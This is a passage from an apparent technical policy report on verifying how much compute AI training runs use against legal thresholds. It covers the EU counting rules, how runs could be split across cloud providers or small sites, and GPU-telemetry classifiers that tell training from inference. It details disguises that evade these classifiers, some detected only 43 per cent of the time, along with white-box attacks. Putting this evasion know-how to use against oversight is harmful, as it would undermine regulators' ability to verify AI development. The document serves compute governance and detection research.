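The most likely reason for the gap is that developers normally measure MFU while training is running smoothly, but a total of GPU-hours can include time when it wasn't. At 41 per cent MFU, the run would have needed only 26 million GPU-hours, which leaves about 4.9 million (16 per cent) unexplained. Crashes probably account for much of this. If each of the 419 failures led to fifteen minutes of lost work and restarting, together they took up about 8 per cent of the 54 days. Saving checkpoints also takes time, and the GPU-hours might include test runs or later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens don't. Meta's MFU may also count attention, which 6PD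 omits.

An MFU measured during smooth running applies only to those hours, and an auditor who applies it to all of Llama's hours would overstate the total compute by 10 to 25 per cent. An auditor with second-by-second records can avoid this error by adding up the computation the chips did in each second, so that idle time adds nothing to the total.

None of this affects Llama's position relative to the two main thresholds, because every plausible total lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. However, confusing the two kinds of utilisation would put the total just above the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws, as the bottom row of the table shows. A developer who used the NVML figure in the formula would wrongly conclude that those laws covered the model, when its compute is little more than a third of the threshold.

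### Runs close to the threshold

The same uncertainties can determine whether a run near the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is counted as above or below it. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 29 days, which is 6.96 million chip-hours and a peak output of 2.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. At 30 per cent it is 0.74 × 10²⁵, and at 50 per cent it is 1.24 × 10²⁵. All three utilisations are plausible, so a verifier who has only billing hours can't tell whether the run exceeded the threshold.

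Dividing the threshold by the peak output gives the average utilisation at which the run would cross the threshold, here 40.4 per cent. The records then need to show whether average utilisation was above or below that figure. If the counters show 38 per cent, with an error of two percentage points either way, the total lies between 0.89 and 0.99 × 10²⁵, and the run was narrowly under the threshold. If the error is three points, the counters can't show whether the run crossed the threshold.

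The token count offers a second test. A dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. If the developer's data records show 12 trillion, the total is 0.72 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 29 per cent. Counters that show 38 per cent would conflict with the declaration. Recomputation could explain the difference, since full recomputation requires 38.7 per cent of a chip's peak speed to achieve an MFU of 29 per cent, but so could several trillion undeclared tokens. The verifier would want to see the job's settings before accusing the developer.

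The European Commission lets developers use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate, and requires them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. It allows this margin because exact figures are hard to get, especially before training ends. That is fair, but the margin is wide for a rule with a sharp threshold at 10²⁵. A developer could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ when the true total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, which is within the margin but over the threshold. With a 30 per cent margin, only an estimate below 0.77 × 10²⁵ shows that a model is under the threshold, and only one above 1.43 × 10²⁵ shows that it is over.

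A verifier with good counters should be able to do better than this, at least for the part of the total from a single training run at a single site.

### What the Commission counts

A model's legal compute total usually covers more than one training run. The compute annex of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) requires developers, as a general rule, to count all the compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what to include and exclude.

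If the developer generates synthetic training data and keeps it private, it counts all the inference used to produce the data, including data it discarded. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges or averages the weights of other models, or starts from existing weights, it also counts the compute used in the earlier training.

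Developers do not need to count the compute they used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, evaluations and safety tests, exploratory research that only informed their staff, or failed synthetic-data experiments whose results they discarded. They also do not need to count the compute used to train *reward models*, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from.

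A made-up example shows how much these rules can matter.

| Work for one model | FLOP (10²⁴) | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, without recomputation | 7.0 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, nine tenths of it discarded | 1.5 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the attempts | 1.2 | Yes, under the general rule |
| Recomputation | 1.0 | No |
| Exploratory runs | 1.5 | No |
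| Evaluations and safety tests | 0.3 | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No |

The chips did 12.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work, which is over the threshold of 10²⁵, but the legal total is only 9.7 × 10²⁴. If an inspector found that the developer had used a fifth of the "exploratory" compute to produce weights that it later merged into the final model, the legal total would reach the threshold.

An auditor can't distinguish these categories using telemetry alone. An exploratory run and the first days of a real one can produce identical counter readings, and the difference lies in what the developer later did with the weights. Generating data takes the same arithmetic whether the developer publishes it or keeps it private. The auditor therefore also has to trace files, by looking up which jobs wrote each dataset and checkpoint and which later jobs read them. Storage logs with file hashes would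 make this fairly easy if the operator kept them from the beginning. Without them, the auditor would be relying on the developer's account of its intentions.

The list leaves some cases unclear. It excludes training a reward model but does not mention running one to score attempts, which would seem to count under the general rule. It also does not mention training steps that the developer had to repeat because a crash erased them. The erased steps contributed nothing to the final weights, but a hardware-based estimate includes their operations unless someone subtracts them.

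The Commission may since have revised its guidelines on general-purpose models, but the evidence is weak. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission's page gives 18 July 2025 and, in May 2026, showed no newer version. The firm describes no change to the counting rules, so the 2026 dates may be errors. The threshold is less settled. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex saw. A developer or auditor should record which version of the rules a calculation used.

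### Runs divided among providers

Calculating a training run's total compute is much harder when a developer uses structuring, splitting the run among several cloud providers. The developer can start training at one provider, then move the checkpoint to a second and continue there, or train at several at once and exchange updates between them.

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect both. Their method has two stages. In the first, each provider compares a job with limits on total operations (assuming the chips run at their theoretical speed), operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. The provider classes the job as "training" if it exceeds all three limits, "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and "non-training" if it exceeds none. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold to catch fragments of a training run,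 and Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶.

The second stage adds up all of a customer's possible training jobs across every provider. It totals jobs that ran one after another, as well as jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a total or its average speed is above the limit, the authorities inspect the customer.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

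- Fewer than about ten cloud providers are able to host frontier training.
- Providers can record the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of each job without looking at the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information on large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months, so a method that forces them to take three years or more is good enough.

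Information sharing between providers is the weakest of these in practice. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do it only in part, and that countries would have to agree on a common procedure. Without it, a provider might notice that a customer's machines exchange a lot of data with certain internet addresses, but it would not know what was running at the other end. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also describes detection as challenging if providers don't share information. The second stage depends on knowing the customer's identity, which is also difficult because a developer could rent through several companies that appear unrelated.

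Seferis and Fist designed the first stage of the defence to flag jobs by size, so it doesn't need to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari are therefore only partly right to object that the whole defence fails if tenants can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist point out that a developer can mix in fake traffic but can't remove the arithmetic that training requires. This is hard to dispute for total operations but less convincing for bandwidth, because the developer can choose a training method that needs less of it.

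Flagging customers by size produces false alarms. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Over three years, that works out at about 1,070 H100s at peak speed for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and only 107 for the EU's 10²⁵. Any customer that kept more chips than that busy for long would qualify for inspection, even if it served a popular chatbot and trained nothing. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. This seems reasonable for customers with tens of thousands of GPUs, but not for everyone who rents a hundred. At the lower threshold, regulators would need a reliable way to rule out inference jobs before inspecting anyone, such as the kind of classifier Rahman and Tajdari have in mind.

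Splitting a run between providers one after another is probably easier to catch than splitting it across them at the same time. The developer has to move a checkpoint, so one provider's logs should show a very large upload, and the next provider's logs should show a download of about the same size soon afterwards. Encryption would hide the contents but not the size, though the developer could pad the file or send it in pieces. Even if nobody notices the transfer, the totals still add up in the second stage.

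Seferis and Fist concede that, for simultaneous training, their method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication. Experiments on models of up to a billion parameters have cut communication by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier run would still exchange a conspicuous amount of data at regular intervals, even after a reduction by a factor of 1,000 or more. They base this argument on the published experiments and do not test the method on real or simulated traffic.

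### Training across distant sites

Developers can have honest reasons to split a training run across several sites, such as not having enough electricity at any one of them. Rahman describes an earlier study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. If the developer declares such a run, the verifier can calculate the compute used at each site and add the results, provided the sites label the run consistently and keep their clocks aligned.

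Concealed runs would use methods that need far less communication. In DiLoCo, the best-known family of these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging its changes with the others. The largest published run of this kind in Rahman's review is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups had reached 10 billion parameters by training across continents, so the methods have advanced quickly. It warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if this progress continues.

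Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much compute a determined developer could put into a training run using small sites, each with the computing power of no more than 16 H100s and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. The limit of 16 comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require larger clusters to be registered. In the simulation, 34 sites with $31 million of hardware pass 10²⁵ FLOP within about two years. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

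Those totals already account for the inefficiency of training across separate sites. At the 34 sites, only 37 per cent of the work is effective, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, all of which would count towards a legal limit on operations. The small sites also limit the size of the model. Rahman estimates that the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary, well-planned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would therefore far exceed the legal limit to get a model that it could have trained legally in a normal data centre.

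The estimate for 10²⁶ is much less reliable than the one for 10²⁵. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. He acknowledges this and considers the broad finding robust, but the exact values very uncertain above 10²⁶.

His conclusion about traffic is nearly the opposite of Seferis and Fist's. In the simulated run at 34 sites, each site exchanges updates every 19 steps and compresses them 150-fold, so it sends around 2,850 times less data than in ordinary training. He puts the traffic at under 40 megabits per second per site, less than the average American home's upload speed, and argues that a developer could disguise it with irregular timing and pauses. The developers of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model, exchanged updates over the internet only once every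 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that a developer could delay each exchange by several steps to blur the traffic pattern.

Rahman is probably right that regular timing is too easy to disguise to be much use as evidence. The comparison with a household is weaker because it concerns connection speed, not how much data people use. A constant 40 megabits per second adds up to 432 GB a day, which few homes use. A small business might, so volume alone would give an investigator reason to look more closely but would not prove anything.

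The two papers also deal with different opponents. Seferis and Fist consider tenants of large clouds, where a provider records every job. Rahman considers a developer that buys its own chips and spreads them over sites unknown to any provider or regulator, so there are no scheduler logs or counters to add up. He considers traffic monitoring and bandwidth limits ineffective against such a developer. He recommends tracking chips from sale, rewarding whistleblowers, and basing registration requirements on memory as well as computing power, since memory limits the size of the model that a small site can train.

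## Telling training from inference with on-chip telemetry

In the earlier example of a site with 20,000 H100s, the operator declared 30.0 million chip-hours of inference. If 12 per cent of those hours were really training, they would be enough, together with the unaccounted hours, for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier can check the declaration by *workload classification*, inferring from a chip's counters what kind of work it did. The method relies on physical differences between training and inference, so it needs no access to the operator's code or data.

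### How training and inference load a chip

The largest difference between training and inference is the backward pass, which roughly triples the arithmetic per token, and with it the energy. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot remove this difference by disguising the workload, because a program that skips the backward pass or the weight update is no longer training. That is true, but the ratio is per token and a GPU's counters do not count tokens, so a chip that draws 600 watts could be training on a few tokens or serving many. A verifier could use the ratio directly only with a trustworthy record of how many tokens the operator had served.

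Training also needs more memory than inference. In a common set-up, it takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages used to update it. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs 112 GB for training, compared with 14 GB for inference. But programs that serve a model to users often reserve most of the remaining memory for their working data, so full memory alone doesn't indicate training.

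Training and inference also differ in timing. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, and each step ends with a weight update, which spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's supply current and found the update especially recognisable. The regular exchange of gradients between chips, described earlier, is another sign of training. The load from inference usually follows users' requests and has two phases. In *prefill*, the model reads the prompt, and arithmetic speed is the main limit, as in most of training. In *decode*, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and memory speed is the main limit.

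A single average of these quantities is not enough to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari measured the *arithmetic intensity* of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, which is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it fetches from memory. They found that 101 of the set-ups (35 per cent) fell within the range for training. These included image models that processed many pictures at once, and prefill, which matched training almost exactly. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, so the overlap in ordinary use could be much smaller. Still, a rule based on arithmetic intensity alone would produce too many false alarms, so a classifier has to use the pattern over time.

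### From counters to a decision

Researchers first built workload classifiers to run data centres better. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents recordings of 3,430 hand-labelled jobs on a university cluster. The jobs ran ten kinds of neural network for vision, language and graph data. Many used several GPUs, so the dataset contains more than 17,000 GPU recordings. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), which describes the project for the US Air Force, lists understanding workloads and cutting carbon emissions among the project's aims. The challenge was to identify which network each job used, as in the research behind the 95 per cent accuracy that Heim and colleagues cited.

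Rahman and Tajdari's classifier determines whether a GPU is training a model, which is the question a compute rule raises. It uses the nine NVML counters described earlier, read once a second. A program splits the readings into *windows*, which are usually 30 seconds long and so contain 270 numbers.

The program then turns each window into 166 *features*, which are summary figures for a classifier to compare. For each of the nine signals, it calculates 13 statistics, including the average, the spread and the maximum. Another 15 features measure how closely the signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier, which helps to detect a repeating cycle. The rest include how fast memory use grows, how regular the power draw is, and how much of the time the chip is idle. With one reading a second, this method can detect only cycles longer than two seconds, so the classifier has to rely on the other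 features for a small model whose training steps take a fraction of a second.

The features go into a *random forest*, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is built from a random sample of labelled windows and classifies a new window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The forest's estimate of the probability that the window shows training is roughly the share of trees that classify it as training. If 312 of the 400 do, the probability is about 0.78. The verifier would flag that window at a decision threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

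Lowering the threshold catches more training but also flags more permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low threshold, while a cloud provider would choose a higher one to avoid bothering customers.

The version they propose for actual use works in two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Otherwise the classifier might learn that 500 watts means training, which could be true of the GPUs in the examples but not of the next GPU model.

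### Results on ordinary and disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were either idle or other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised. They used all windows from a given run for either fitting or testing, never both, because windows from the same run can be nearly identical.

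On 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Window length made little difference, and accuracy was still 98.15 per cent at five seconds. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 89.8 per cent, so high accuracy depends on combinations of features rather than a separate cut-off for each one.

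The study presents the 98.2 per cent accuracy as a result for undisguised work, but the figure comes from 1,396 runs, almost the whole collection, including disguised runs. When the classifier was tested on a disguised run, it had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were missing from its examples. Using undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn and fitted the classifier to the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out model was 100 per cent for eight of the nine and above 99 per cent for the B200. This is encouraging for a regulator who can't test every new chip, but it tests new hardware more than new work, because many of the same programs ran on several GPUs and the classifier had probably learned from the same program on a different chip. Accuracy was 97.6 per cent when they held out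 an undisguised program instead. Fitting the classifier to a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent from one data-centre GPU to another, but often fell below 50 per cent from a consumer GPU to a data-centre GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against disguises in five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises, measured how well they worked, and refitted the classifier with examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would do against a new family, they left out one family at a time when fitting it and tested it on that family.

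| Kind of disguise | Detected with no disguises among the examples | Detected with other disguises among the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Methods that use several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
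| Methods designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The middle column shows that a classifier fitted only to honest work is nearly useless against some disguises. Fitting it to examples of other disguises as well improves detection a great deal, and including examples of the disguise itself brings detection to 100 per cent in every row.

The mean detection rate for unseen disguises was 95.2 per cent over 18 families, or 92.2 per cent over all 20 when the two *white-box* families are included, for which the attacker could study an earlier version of the classifier. Later work has confused these means with the pooled rate of 98.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, give 98.2 per cent as the mean across unseen strategies. The means count every family equally, but a real evader would choose whichever disguise worked best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates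 below 90 per cent, and the lowest was 43 per cent.

Before Rahman and Tajdari refitted their classifier, white-box attacks evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time. They describe such attacks as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. They have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it. This is good for research, but if a regulator used the public version, every operator could practise evading it. The regulator would need to fit its own version, keep it private and update it often.

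When outsiders are inspecting an operator, these results hold only if there is a protected way to read the counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that no such method exists yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores timing and memory measurements for cases where nobody can trust the counters.

WAVE (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes more detailed measurements. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 counters for each kernel to identify inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. It reads the counters with Nsight Compute, the profiler that makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

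The accuracy figures don't show which method is better, because the tasks differ. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests of whether a model running inference is at least, or at most, a claimed size. The claimed sizes are 25 per cent above or below the true size. Detailed kernel measurements could be useful for such a spot check, where a slow answer doesn't matter. Only the NVML method is practical for continuous monitoring of thousands of GPUs.

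### When training is rare

When training is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, about 62 per cent of the runs were training, and 97.4 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct. A site that is supposed to run only inference may do very little training. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 windows.

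| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 12% | 11,868 | 2,693 | 82% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

If 1 per cent of the windows come from training, three flags in four are false. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06 per cent to about 0.11 per cent for nine in ten flags to be correct. A site with 20,000 GPUs produces 57.6 million 30-second windows a day, so the classifier would raise about 1.8 million false flags a day even if the site did no training.

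The false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent may not hold at a real site either. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their data do not include inference for many users at once, which is the main work of a large inference site. That work mixes prefill and decode for different users on the same chip, and its false-positive rate could be higher or lower.

Unreliable flags can still support a useful estimate of the total:

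training share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example at the start of this section, 12 per cent of the declared inference hours were actually training. The classifier would flag 14.6 per cent of the windows, compared with 3.1 per cent if all the hours were inference. That difference is large enough to justify asking for more records, but only if the verifier knows the false-positive rate for the site's own work. A site that ran only inference would give the same result if its workload triggered the classifier 14.6 per cent of the time. The estimate also assumes that the training is undisguised. If disguise reduced the classifier's recall to 43 per cent, the flagged share would be only 7.9 per cent.

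Waiting for several flags in a row would not reliably solve the verifier's problem, because windows from the same job are not independent. If errors were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.0306³, or about one in 35,000. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, however, a new 30-second window started every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. Even windows that do not overlap come from the same program on the same chip, and a program that resembles training will probably still resemble it an hour later. Kimpson found that one published detector, which uses supply current, flagged every window of declared prefill as training.

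A standard formula gives the number of independent windows that would be worth as much as *n* related ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two windows from the same job. An hour contains 120 windows, which provide about as much evidence as two independent windows if *r* is 0.5, or nine if *r* is 0.1. Requiring several flags in a row therefore removes brief errors, such as those at program start-up, but does little to prevent false flags on a permitted program that always looks like training.

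The verifier should therefore measure the error rate per job as well as per window, and test the classifier on many different kinds of permitted work rather than on long recordings of a few. The same applies to missed training. An average detection rate of 43 per cent could mean the classifier flags 43 per cent of the windows in every disguised run, which would stand out within a day. It could also mean that some versions of the disguise are nearly always caught and others are nearly always missed, in which case a month of monitoring might find nothing.

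### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step into generating attempts, scoring them and learning from the scores. Only the last phase contains a backward pass and a weight update. In ordinary training on fixed data, by contrast, forward and backward passes take up most of the compute.

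Engineers trying to speed up reinforcement learning have measured the share of time spent on generation. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half of the training time for a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on four GPUs. In *RollPacker* (2025), on a task where a second model judged the answers, generation took 71 per cent of the time, scoring 7 per cent and training 22 per cent. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports higher shares for models that write long answers. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, generation took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 or more, it took over 95 per cent.

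The share of resources used for generation also depends on factors other than answer length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes 70 per cent of computing resources at the same 16,000-token limit. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists other factors: the size of the model, the task, the number of attempts and the work needed to score them. The measurements come from particular systems, mostly in papers that propose ways to make generation faster, so they may overrepresent cases where it is slow. But they all show generation taking a large share, and they agree with the figure of around four fifths in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

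*SortedRL* notes that memory speed limits generation, as it does in most systems that serve models to users, and that a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one batch of attempts. A GPU would therefore produce 30 to 40 consecutive windows with no backward pass. If the same GPU then performs the update, the verifier can find at least some training windows in the job. If the developer uses separate groups of GPUs for generation and updates, most of the chips in the run never do work that a classifier would recognise as training.

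Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs includes supervised training, fine-tuning and several ways of dividing a model among GPUs, but no reinforcement learning, so their results give no direct evidence of how the classifier would label it. Labeling the chips that generate outputs during reinforcement learning as "inference" would correctly describe what those chips are doing but hide the fact that they are part of a training run.

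The effect of that label depends on what the verifier is calculating. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it once takes about six more. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic, even when it takes more than 80 per cent of the time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. A FLOP total based only on the training windows would then be about a quarter too low, while a chip-hour count based on the same windows would miss most of the run. Developers often discard some attempts, which raises generation's share of the arithmetic.

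A verifier can avoid some of this by classifying the whole job rather than each chip. If the scheduler lists the generating and training chips under one job, a backward pass on any of them identifies the job as training. If it doesn't, the verifier could look for new weights arriving at the generating chips after each update.

Timing might also help. In the synchronous designs that *RollPacker* describes, generation must finish before training begins, so chips that finish early sit idle until the longest attempt is done. A group of servers that slows down and restarts together every 20 minutes does not look much like one serving a public chatbot. None of these studies tested timing as a way to detect training, and it would probably work less well for asynchronous designs such as *Laminar* (2025), where generation and training can overlap.

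### Fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data

Ordinary fine-tuning has a backward pass and a weight update, so a classifier should recognise it. The harder cases involve *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, instead of twice as much, and the weight update is very small. Rahman and Tajdari included 42 undisguised LoRA runs. The disguise with the 43 per cent detection rate also used LoRA, so the smaller physical difference between training and inference seems to matter once someone tries to hide the training.

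Missing such a job matters little under a compute threshold. LoRA training of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer would need more than 35,000 such jobs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Missing one would matter far more under a rule that prohibited any modification of a particular model, because one short job could be a breach.

In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The chips that run the larger model do only inference, and the smaller model's chips do ordinary training, possibly months later and in another building. Telemetry from the larger model's chips therefore cannot show whether its outputs will be used for training. Better classifiers cannot solve this problem, because the text is used after the measurement. Synthetic data raises the same problem, and in both cases the verifier has to trace the files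 as described earlier.

Reinforcement learning may make such files more valuable. Developers normally discard a model's attempts at training tasks after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as another record of what the model learned. If another model can acquire much of the same ability from that text, a dataset of these attempts could be almost as important to a regulator as a checkpoint, even though the chips that generated most of it were running inference.

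A classifier can also flag work that never produces a trained model. Kimpson's current-based detector flagged every window of a run that discarded all its weight updates. A flag is therefore evidence that a chip did something resembling training. The verifier needs to find a saved checkpoint to show that the work changed a model.

### From eight GPUs to a cluster

Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used eight GPUs in one server, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. The largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters, although they ran inference on models with up to 671 billion.

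The results suggest that larger jobs may be easier to detect. The classifier caught disguised training on several GPUs at least 99.6 per cent of the time, even when its examples did not include that disguise. The researchers credit the distinctive traffic between chips. But much of that traffic uses NVLink, which the nine counters do not cover, because NVML's traffic readings here are only for PCIe. The classifier must therefore have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilisation while the chips waited for each other. Those effects could look different across thousands of servers, where data also travels over a slower network.

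*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) labels each telemetry sample by whether arithmetic or memory limited performance, then combines the samples to describe the whole job. It also measures how unevenly the work is spread across the job's GPUs. A verifier could similarly combine and compare the estimated probabilities of training across a job's chips, which might reveal a reinforcement learning run in which some chips generate outputs while others train. But combining the chips' results would not remove errors they all share. A classifier that is wrong about a program on one server will probably be wrong about it on 2,000, so the job should count as one test of the classifier, not 2,000.

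Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training would be uneconomic at frontier scale, because every disguise they tried slowed the work or wasted energy. This is plausible for a developer racing commercial competitors, but a government hiding a programme might accept a run that took twice as long. They also leave the question of how much white-box attacks reduce performance to future work.

The tests also did not cover AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon chips, which have their own counters. Applying the method at a site that uses those chips would require new recordings of both training and inference.

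## Checking the operator's records against independent measurements

An operator that forged its counters could defeat Rahman and Tajdari's classifier without changing any jobs. A verifier therefore wants at least one measurement that the operator cannot edit. The verifier can put its own sensor on the power supply of a single GPU, install a meter on a rack or a building, or send a chip a task and time the reply. The operator can still affect these measurements by changing what the chips do, but most such changes slow the work or waste energy, while altering a number in a file takes almost no effort.

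| Measurement | What it can resolve | What it cannot resolve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on one GPU | The type of work, within seconds | Whose job it is; total energy, with the probes tested so far | Recordings from one GPU model |
| Rack meter | Whether the rack is idle; the rhythm of a training job that fills much of it | Which chip did the work | Simulation |
| Building meter | Total energy; the rhythm of a job that takes a large share of the power | Small jobs; which of several training jobs produced a rhythm | Simulation |
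| Timed task | Whether a chip has spare speed or memory at that moment | What else the chip is running | Laboratory tests on two GPU models |

### A probe on one GPU's supply

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. They ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each of these 93 workloads ten times, which gave 930 five-second traces.

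A random forest then sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The features it used depend only on the pattern of the current, not its size. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy stayed at 92 per cent or higher when the sampling rate fell from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, so a much cheaper recorder might be good enough.

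Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. They fitted the detector to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, but the other only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that checks directly for the weight update raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. This figure is weaker evidence than the others because they designed the rule for the disguise that the detector had most often missed. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

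The recordings leave out some conditions that a real site would have. The inference was all prefill, so the study does not show how the detector handles decode. Every training trace also contained at least one complete weight update. If a large run takes 11 seconds per step, more than half of five-second recordings would miss the update, and the verifier would have to record for longer. The verifier would also need a different sensor for the many GPUs in large clusters that plug straight into a circuit board and have no separate cable to clamp.

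### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of training, preferably including disguised training. Kimpson tested an alternative that doesn't need such examples. The verifier makes a reference recording of the permitted work on the operator's own GPU, then flags anything that doesn't resemble that recording.

The model is an *isolation forest*, a set of 500 decision trees that split the reference data at random. A window of current that is unlike the rest ends up on its own after a few splits, which gives it a high score. The alarm threshold is the score that only 5 per cent of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceed. The monitor examines five seconds of current at a time, moving forward one second each time, and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

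Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Most of these figures come from recordings that Kimpson had used while developing the method, but a continuous test used data from a separate day. On that day, 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. Kimpson counted all 188 as detected, but in 47 of them the alarm was already on when the training began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

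An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors follow up with questions rather than an accusation.

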